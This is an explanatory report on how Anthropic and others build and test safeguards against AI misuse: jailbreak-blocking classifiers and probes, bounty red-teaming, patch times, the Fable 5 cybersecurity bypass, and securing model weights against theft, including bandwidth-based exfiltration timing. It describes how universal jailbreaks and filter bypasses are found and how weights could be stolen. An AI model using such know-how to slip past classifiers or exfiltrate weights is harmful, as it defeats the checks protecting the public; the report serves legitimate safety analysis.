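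Some scientists need the content that the filters block. Anthropic vets these customers by hand, checking their legitimacy, security and record of following the rules. It then lifts particular blocks for approved customers and continues to monitor them. Anyone who steals an approved customer's access key could use the exemption to get past the filters, so the company pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets.

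Many customers reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic runs the same classifiers and exemption rules there, with some technical differences in how it monitors conversations and patches flaws. It also has to plan for failures. If the output classifiers fail and the model keeps answering harmful questions, Anthropic considers that somewhat worse than having a universal jailbreak in circulation for the same period.

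### Monitoring and patching after launch

Work on the safeguards continued after launch. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the live classifiers missed and measure how often those classifiers block harmless requests. The bounty moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 at launch. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, so a tester who needs 50 hours could earn up to $520 an hour.

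When somebody reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and retrains the classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 old attack prompts, training on variations of the earlier half and testing on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and checking the result took another hour or two, but deploying a new classifier can take days. The new classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of the harmless questions in one graduate-level biology set, up from 17.9%.

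In its launch assessment, Anthropic expected to make such adjustments in 1 to 10 days in many cases. An attack that exposes a basic weakness in the design could take weeks or months to deal with.

Even with safeguards it regards as sufficient, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. A model could therefore be intermittently exposed to misuse for up to 36 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak took ten days to fix, that would amount to about four to seven jailbreaks a year.

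Whether that is acceptable depends on how an attacker would use the model. Anthropic's experts think a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would cut him off before he finished. But he might instead get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely that is. It left such short encounters out of its main analysis, though its classifiers try to block them too. The estimate also excludes jailbreaks that an attacker keeps secret. Anthropic thinks those are unlikely to last, because people hunting for the bounty would also be looking for them.

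In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks, so far only for cybersecurity. A jailbreak gets more points the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more tasks it works on, the less effort it takes to turn into an attack and the more easily others could find it. The points determine its level, from 0 to 4. Staff can then raise the level, for instance because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

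### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has measured how much safeguards slow a skilled attacker by attacking leading companies' systems with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. On the later one, this took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

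That is a roughly 40-fold increase in half a year, but it comes from only two systems, which the institute doesn't name, so it doesn't show an industry trend. Seven hours is also just one working day, and the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The biology thresholds concern novices, who the institute expects would need far longer than its own experts. The institute also measures whether the model complied, and a compliant answer may still be wrong.

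The four who succeeded in the public challenge took longer, averaging 50 hours. The two figures come from different systems, questions and attackers, so the gap between them doesn't show which company's filters are better. It does suggest that bounty results overstate how long a professional team would take.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published the same month, Xander Davies of the institute said his team needed about 5 hours to break one model's protections on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its protections on other harmful subjects (Davies, 2025). He attributes the difference to effort and investment. Across the models in one public competition, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so a developer can't count on its next model being safer because it is more capable. This is one reason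 lags open up, since general training can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product, while developers have to build the protections separately.

### The 2026 version

By January 2026, Anthropic had a classifier system that needed much less compute. The company's first design had judged the prompt and the answer separately, and testers had learned to exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer alongside the prompt, which was more robust but needed 50% more compute. They offset the increase by checking in two stages, as OpenAI also does with its biology monitors.

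The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's own internal activity while it writes. The model has already done most of the computing that the probe needs. For a mid-sized open model, the paper's estimate is about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier, or about 21,000 times as many. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a full classifier, and the system blocks on a weighted combination:

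final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The 2025 formula left one problem in training such a probe unsolved. Two answers can begin with the same harmless sentence even though only one goes on to something dangerous. If every position counts equally, training pushes the probe's estimate for the shared sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues weighted each position t by exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's smoothed score there, and divided by the total so that the weights add up to 1. A position with a score of +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe receives almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless but a large one for a confident false alarm.

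The paper compares four systems. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
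| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic put the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% in the first paper. It put the refusal rate at 0.05%, down from 0.38%, based on a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The improvement in refusals is smaller when compared with the system that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

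Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. It has the lowest rate of weaknesses in the table, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the system were no stronger than the first one, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that it is cheaper is much firmer than the evidence that it is harder to break. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

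These improvements came about eight months after the safeguard launched. Measuring build time only up to launch leaves them out, even though they made it cheap to protect every conversation.

### What carries over to the next model or subject

The method carries over to a new model, as does much of what supports it: the software that generates examples, the systems that stop an answer midway, the bounty programme and the vetting of customers. A separate classifier can also guard a new model, because it reads text and doesn't depend on what produced it. Sharma and colleagues found that the strength of the whole system depended mainly on the classifier. A probe, however, reads the internal activity of one particular model, so each new model needs its own.

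Replacing the list of uses is slow, as the release of Claude Fable 5 showed in 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with strong safeguards for public use. The 2025 biology list was designed to stop beginners. Fable 5 could outdo experts on some complex biological tasks, so Anthropic also worried about skilled attackers who can pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. It had no precise list for that threat, so when it released the model on June 9, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model.

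Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the list with outside experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it. The update came out on August 7, 59 days after launch, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it cut diverted biology questions by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which left the model unusable for professional biologists. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until the filters were more precise would have delayed its release by weeks or months.

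The new classifier took two months, far less than the 7 to 20 months the first version took. Reusing the method must account for some of the difference, but the job was also smaller. An existing classifier already blocked nearly everything, and the new one only had to let more through. A developer can build a crude filter quickly if it is willing to block legitimate users, but telling those users apart from dangerous ones takes longer.

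Cybersecurity is a better test of applying the method to a new subject. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public months after warning that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Fable 5's cybersecurity filters have the same two-stage design as the biology ones, a probe followed by a classifier, but SC Media reported that Anthropic had trained new classifiers on harmful cybersecurity conversations and automated attacks. Although the company already had the design, it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the problem.

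The list for cybersecurity was harder to write because defenders and attackers often do the same thing, such as breaking into a network. They differ in who is asking and whose permission they have, which a classifier can't determine from the text. Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Until it has a better way of recognising legitimate users, it blocks the first two groups and, as a margin of safety, a large share of the third.

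Outside bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, according to Claims Journal (2026), but Amazon researchers found a narrower way past its cybersecurity filters. After learning of it, the US government placed the model under export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. By June 30 the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though it also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capabilities that weaker public models lacked. The patch took at most 18 days from the government's order, which fits the "days to weeks" that the company promised in 2025 for biology.

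Partner platforms added a further delay. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products on July 1, but its return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was still under way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

### Whether the policy made the difference

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like the Responsible Scaling Policy. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to solve the problem. The policy also gave busy teams in other departments a reason to help, and an executive in charge of it met with them regularly and was consulted on important decisions. Without such a policy, he thinks, some people would have taken the work seriously and others wouldn't, and the filters would have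 been weak.

He is not a neutral source, because he helped to invent this kind of policy and later led its rewriting. The UK institute's finding that protection depends on effort and investment is consistent with his explanation, but it would be equally consistent if fear of scandal or regulation had motivated the effort. There is no similar company without a policy to compare against.

Karnofsky is much less sure that the result was worth the effort. He doesn't put beginners with biological weapons among the very worst dangers from AI, and the engineers who built the filters could have worked on something else. The inconclusive laboratory trial of mid-2025 models somewhat supports his doubt. His main argument that the effort was worthwhile is that the company learned how to build strong defences against misuse in general. The cybersecurity filters partly support this, since Anthropic had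 a tested design to start from in 2026, but it still needed twice the staff to finish them.

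## How long does it take to secure model weights?

Published estimates of the time needed to secure model weights run from about a year for the most urgent measures to around five years for protection against the most capable states. This security can take much longer to build than a filter, and it has to work before a dangerous model exists because a company can't take back stolen weights the way it can retrain a broken filter. A thief needs only some knowledge of the model's design and enough computing power to run the stolen copy, and nothing the company changes on its own systems will affect that copy.

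### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It has five levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system can probably stop. The researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and the experts estimated which attackers could manage each one.

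| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, prompt software updates, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for access, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
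| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

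The levels build on each other, so a system at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3. A company can't make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another. If a researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can steal that copy instead of the guarded one. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

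RAND gives rough times for two groups of measures, but not for reaching each security level. The urgent group includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access, setting up a programme against insider threats and paying outsiders to simulate serious attacks. RAND thought a company could do most of this within about a year if it made the work a priority, and that the frontier companies had not yet fully done it. Most of these measures belong to SL3, so a year is the closest RAND comes to an estimate for that level. It is probably too short, because SL3 also includes many measures that are not on the urgent list.

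The slower group of measures is meant to stop the most capable attackers. It includes physical limits on the connections between the weights and the outside world, completely isolated networks for training, and new hardware that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights. RAND wrote that developing and installing these measures might take significant time, and gave five years as an example rather than a forecast. In 2024 it judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and it expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

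It is also unclear when model weights would count as secure. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. RAND advises companies that must climb several levels within a few years to identify the higher-level measures that take a long time and start on them while still working through the lower levels.

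### Anthropic's ASL-3 security

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it secured its model weights. The work ran alongside the biology filters, from the 2023 policy to the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it also took between 7 and 20 months. Some of the work is older, since Anthropic wrote publicly about requiring a second person's approval for access to weights as early as July 2023.

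Anthropic reported adding more than 100 controls. To access the weights, an employee now has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to get the weights.

Anthropic's staff computers run only software the company has approved, which is known as allowlisting. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software together stop less sophisticated malware. In the code that handles weights and security, every change must carry a cryptographic signature showing who made it, and some changes need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes so that the additional checks don't slow engineers down much.

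Anthropic had expected that 5% to 10% of its employees would need to work on security. When it activated ASL-3, 5.2% did, including people in what it called "security-adjacent" roles.

Much of the rest was common practice at security-conscious companies, such as central logs, vetted suppliers and decoys for intruders. Anthropic could copy these measures from existing standards, which helps explain why the work took only months. The exception was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic described as more experimental.

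At launch, Anthropic called its version of that limit "preliminary". It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make stealing the weights before anyone noticed very difficult, which implies that they were not yet. It was still working through exceptions to its controls and ways around them, and wanted better figures on how quickly staff closed those gaps. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and suggested improvements, and Anthropic promised further reviews of how well the controls worked in practice.

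ASL-3 also covers a narrower range of attackers than RAND's SL3. It excludes state hackers who specifically target Anthropic and, since a policy change that same month, employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Insiders are a central concern of SL3, so the 7 to 20 months are the time Anthropic took to reach a working first version of a weaker standard.

### Limits on outgoing data

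A limit on outgoing data turns the size of the weights into a defence. Frontier models take up terabytes, while most of the messages that leave a data centre are small. Suppose a model's weights occupy 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes, and the company lets no more than 10 megabytes a second leave the secure systems. A thief who has taken over those systems completely, and uses the whole allowance, needs

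2,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours.

If outbound traffic is limited to 1 megabyte a second, stealing the weights takes about 23 days. That gives the company time to notice the traffic and cut the connection, though the limit alone does not prevent the theft. If staff reliably spot a leak within three days, the 1-megabyte limit is enough, but a 10-megabyte limit is too high because the theft would take only about 2.3 days.

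A thief may not need an exact copy. People who run models on cheaper hardware often store each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The table also includes a copy compressed to a quarter of the original size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to steal 2 terabytes | Time to steal a 0.5-terabyte compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
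| 10 MB per second | 56 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 MB per second | 231 days | 58 days |

The number of copies also affects how long a theft takes. If the company keeps the full weights at ten sites, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, a thief inside all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 2.3 days instead of 23. This is a good reason to follow RAND's advice to keep the weights on only a few systems.

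Setting a low limit on outgoing data is easy for a model that nobody outside the company uses, but harder for a commercial product. At 50 tokens a second, a plain-text answer takes up about 200 bytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second allows about 5,000 answers at a time, with nothing left for images or video. A popular product needs far more, so the company has to raise the limit or run more copies, and both make theft faster. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe harm to legitimate users.

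It also matters whether software or hardware enforces the limit, because an intruder who controls the software may be able to switch the limit off. RAND requires hardware enforcement at SL4 and above, since at that level it no longer trusts software for critical protections. Anthropic regards its limits as a step towards disconnecting the weights from outside networks if that becomes necessary.

### Why the highest levels cannot be bought late

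A company can hire consultants, buy security software and remove people's access within weeks, but SL5 also depends on things that take years to make. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists to identify them. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only the requirements with long lead times. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

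The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Hardly anyone would want to work under SL5 rules before they had to, so the task force is trying to get the slow parts done first and let companies decide later.

The buildings come first because their protections are hard to add later. Everything with access to the weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, in rooms built to the standard that American intelligence agencies use for secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them, and builders install radio shielding during construction. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them.

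Inside this network, the systems that handle the weights directly form a smaller "weight enclave". Only tested and signed code can run there, and researchers can't write and run code on the spot. A physical limit caps how much data can leave over the network, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices. That could make it impossible to train one model at several sites, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to avoid the problem.

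The chips take years as well. An SL5 chip decrypts the weights only inside itself, and it can block access even from the computer it is plugged into. Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide some of this protection but depend on the host computer's processor for part of it, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. An AI company that asks for more protection after a chip has gone on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

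The draft also sorts staff into five levels of trust. Only people at the top level could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Companies would repeat background checks every 13 to 18 months, and for the top two levels they would also interview the employee and people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against a hostile state and suggest companies may need government help or even new laws.

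In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argues that copying the government's own methods would not work well either. American security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its key engineers are not US citizens, and few of those engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre. Splitting projects into sealed compartments would also reduce productivity too much. Thiergart said in the May 2025 talk that the task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, or by 2028. Ten months later, the date in the draft was 2028 or 2029.

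Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, thinks that companies will not do this by themselves, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and any company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating the defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. The government would pay for research on secure chips, help companies to vet their staff and run quarterly mock attacks using real spies' methods. It would also build and own secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

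Nevo would start with small pilot sites that could run a finished model but not train one from scratch. They could serve as emergency shelters for models found to be dangerous only after training. Moving a model to one would end its exposure to theft soon after the discovery, provided nobody had already copied the weights.

RAND's five-year estimate, counted from 2024, and the task force's target both give a date of about 2029. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because the task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND and consulted a few of the same experts. Nobody has yet built an SL5 site for a frontier model, so there is no finished project to check the estimates against.

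### Two years of warning

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would probably cross its next thresholds. People generally took the old policy to mean that such models would need protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for example by offering models only in very limited settings. On the same day, Anthropic moved this level of security from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

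Karnofsky had led that revision, so he had a reason to stress how hard the old requirement was. But people who want SL5 built largely agree with him about the timing. The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI models can automate AI research.

Two years from February 2026 is February 2028, just after the start of the period in which the task force hopes to make SL5 available. If SL5 becomes available only at the end of 2029, it will be 22 months late, and switching it on could take another six months.

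The lag would be much longer if the company started work only after a test result. Under Anthropic's 2023 testing rules, with effective compute growing 10-fold a year, a test gave at most 9.3 months of warning, so a five-year build would leave a lag of at least 50.7 months, or more than four years. If the buildings, chips and vetted staff were already in place and only the last six months of work remained, a well-timed test would leave no lag, while a badly timed one, with 2.1 months of warning, would leave a lag of 3.9 months.

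The best argument for paying for SL5 before anyone knows whether it will be necessary is that preparing early would cut a lag of years to a few months at worst. But a company may never use the expensive buildings it pays for. Nevo argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI development, since nobody has to switch the protections on. That seems right for construction but less so for staffing, because engineers who design secure networks would otherwise be working on something else.

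Far-off targets can also discourage the people who are supposed to meet them. Karnofsky said preparations for the level after ASL-3 lacked the urgency of the earlier work. The goals were so daunting and abstract that staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

### Where the companies stand

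AI companies do not publish their security level on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate it. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were far behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published two months later, puts every company below SL3. The two estimates could both be right if the leading companies had implemented much of SL3 without completing it, which would also fit Anthropic's account of its own controls that spring.

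Both estimates are more than a year old, and the companies have done more to secure their weights since. In August 2026, OpenAI was still improving the protection of its Astra model's weights.

On October 9, 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed the weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

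In the other incident, security researchers at the start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

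The weights stayed out of reach in both cases, which is mildly reassuring. But one brief break-in by researchers doesn't show how well the same systems would withstand a state willing to spend months attacking them. RAND's interviewees with national security experience said the public never hears about the vast majority of the most serious state operations, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened.

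Security levels can also fall without any change to the defences. In 2024, RAND estimated what each kind of attacker can do, and warned that its estimates might change substantially. A year later, Thiergart pointed out that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. If criminals get such tools, or newer ones like Anthropic's Mythos, a system that would have stopped them in 2024 may no longer do so. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers, because they have to test new tools and get them approved first. A company may therefore have to keep improving its defences to stay at SL3.

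### Weights or general security?

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with speeding up the hiring of security staff, but he worries that the company concentrated on protecting weights, especially by limiting outgoing data, at the expense of "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that would help against all sorts of attackers. He considers the limits on outgoing data a pretty good bet, though debatable, and thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower version of its ASL-3 standard without them. He takes some of the blame because he used to stress weight security himself, and he now has a better sense of how hard it is to achieve against the strongest attackers.

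The Cathedral break-in fits his worry, because the agents came in through an ordinary business tool. RAND's experts would also sympathise, since many of them stressed the need for sound, modern basic systems without being asked. RAND generally advises companies to get the controls at one security level working well before investing in the next.

Anthropic defends the limits by arguing that the work on them also made its staff better at detecting and responding to intrusions in general. To restrict outgoing data, they first had to find out how it was leaving the company's systems.

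The techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, studies how to protect them. A thief can learn some of these methods from a conversation, a glimpse of a screen or a microphone in a meeting room. A data transfer limit that makes copying a model's weights take 23 days would let 10 kilobytes of code through in a hundredth of a second.

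Protecting ideas disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does, because the ideas are in people's heads, messages and notebooks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include sealed facilities in the top two levels of their scale, along with restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. They advise any company that may one day need such protection to plan its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if it won't complete them for years.

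For a model that has crossed a biology or hacking threshold, stolen weights are a more immediate danger than stolen ideas. A thief who has only the ideas still has to train a model, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND estimated in 2024 that a thief with the weights could run a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

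## Was Anthropic ready when it activated its biology safeguards in May 2025?

Anthropic's protections against biological misuse were working when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Its security also met the company's own standard, but Anthropic had loosened that standard eight days earlier, and one of the main controls was still a first version. Outsiders cannot tell how long the model's weights existed before the security was in place.

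### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its baseline standard. ASL-2 requires training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and security that can stop most opportunistic thieves. Anthropic judged that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold to need nothing more. But it had improved on some tests used as proxies for biological weapons work, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon.

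After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed those protections. It wanted them in place before they were required, and it wanted to start early on fixing the faults it expected to find.

Applying ASL-3 safeguards was optional for Anthropic in the spring, but by May it was mandatory. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat it as having crossed. The tests of Opus 4 were unclear, so the policy required ASL-3.

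How long Anthropic had to prepare depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Time until Opus 4's release |
|---|---|---|
| First Responsible Scaling Policy | September 19, 2023 | 611 days, about 20 months |
| Published plan for ASL-3 safeguards | October 15, 2024 | 219 days, about 7 months |
| Decision to use ASL-3 for the next top model | After Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release on February 24, 2025 | Less than 87 days, under 3 months |

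Anthropic took between 7 and 20 months to build its biology filters. If it had started only after the decision, three months before Opus 4's release, the filters would have been ready 4 to 17 months after the release. The late decision did no harm because the work was already well under way, and Anthropic had many of the planned security measures in place by October 2024.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

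Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives test results for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Some tests had two cutoffs. A result below the lower one was evidence that a model did not need ASL-3, a result above the upper one was evidence that it did, and a result in between was inconclusive.

| Test | Lower mark | Upper mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
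| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | 2.8 times | 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered at least as well as experts, out of 33 | None | 27 | 17 | 17 |

The two virology tasks gave the most worrying results. Each required a model to plan the acquisition of a pathogen end to end, including the laboratory protocols, using only software tools. The scores count a model's best work over five attempts. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one task and came close on the other, and did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both.

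Opus 4's result in the planning trial was below the lower mark, which looks more reassuring, but it is uncertain because each group had only eight to ten people. The control group averaged 25%, with a margin of 13 points either way. People with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 1.7 times the control group's average if the true average was 38%, but 5.3 times if it was 12%, which is above the upper mark.

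The upper mark was also impossible to reach. Nobody can score more than 100%, so if the control group averages 25%, people with a model can score at most 4 times as much. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 points, because the largest possible gain was 75. With this control group, the trial could provide evidence that a model was below the threshold, but it could not have confirmed that one had crossed it.

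Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days trying to get weapons advice from the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

Other results were less worrying. Opus 4 matched the experts on one fewer weapons question than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. It reached the human baseline on three of four sets of laboratory biology questions, but Anthropic's threshold required all four. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

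### Why Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out a crossing

The threshold concerns someone with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year to work. Anthropic's tests with people lasted two or three days, and its other tests involved no human participants. The company relied on a probabilistic model to estimate from the test scores how likely an attacker would be to succeed. The later laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not settle that question either.

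The definition is also vague. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly" help such a person, compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted in the policy that it did not know how to choose a specific cut-off, and it kept an unpublished list of abilities that would worry it. Two well-informed people could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

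Anthropic had also concentrated on tests that could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model. Such tests make sense for avoiding the release of a dangerous model by mistake, but when one fails to rule out those capabilities, the company learns only that it cannot be sure. Harder questions of the same kind would have helped little. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*, AI models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

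Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the danger more starkly than the company's documents did. He told TIME that the company's modelling suggested somebody might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu. But his "might" is compatible with the company's official position that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold.

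This evidence was thin, but Anthropic's rivals had published less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI developers that July, lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic.

A team at Anthropic compiled the highest scores that any version of Opus 4 had reached during training, and a separate team criticised its report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then made the decision. Anthropic released Opus 4 while it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3, and said it might return to the weaker protections if the model did not.

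### What happened to Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2, after concluding that it had not improved enough to need stronger safeguards. The Deloitte testers found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. In the planning trial, people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the control group, compared with 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

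The case for clearing Sonnet 4 has weak points. The model scored above the lower mark on both virology tasks, which put it in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic ran the planning trial with an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. The trial also had the same noisy control group. If that group's true average was 12%, people with Sonnet 4 scored 3.5 times as high, which is above the mark for acceptable risk. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

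In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), a series of short posts, the AI safety researcher doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4, or other models weaker than Opus 4, had crossed the capability threshold. He argued that models already beat expert virologists on some of the best available tests, and that the risk was too poorly understood for confidence. He raised the same doubt about other companies, but said Anthropic's reasoning was more transparent.

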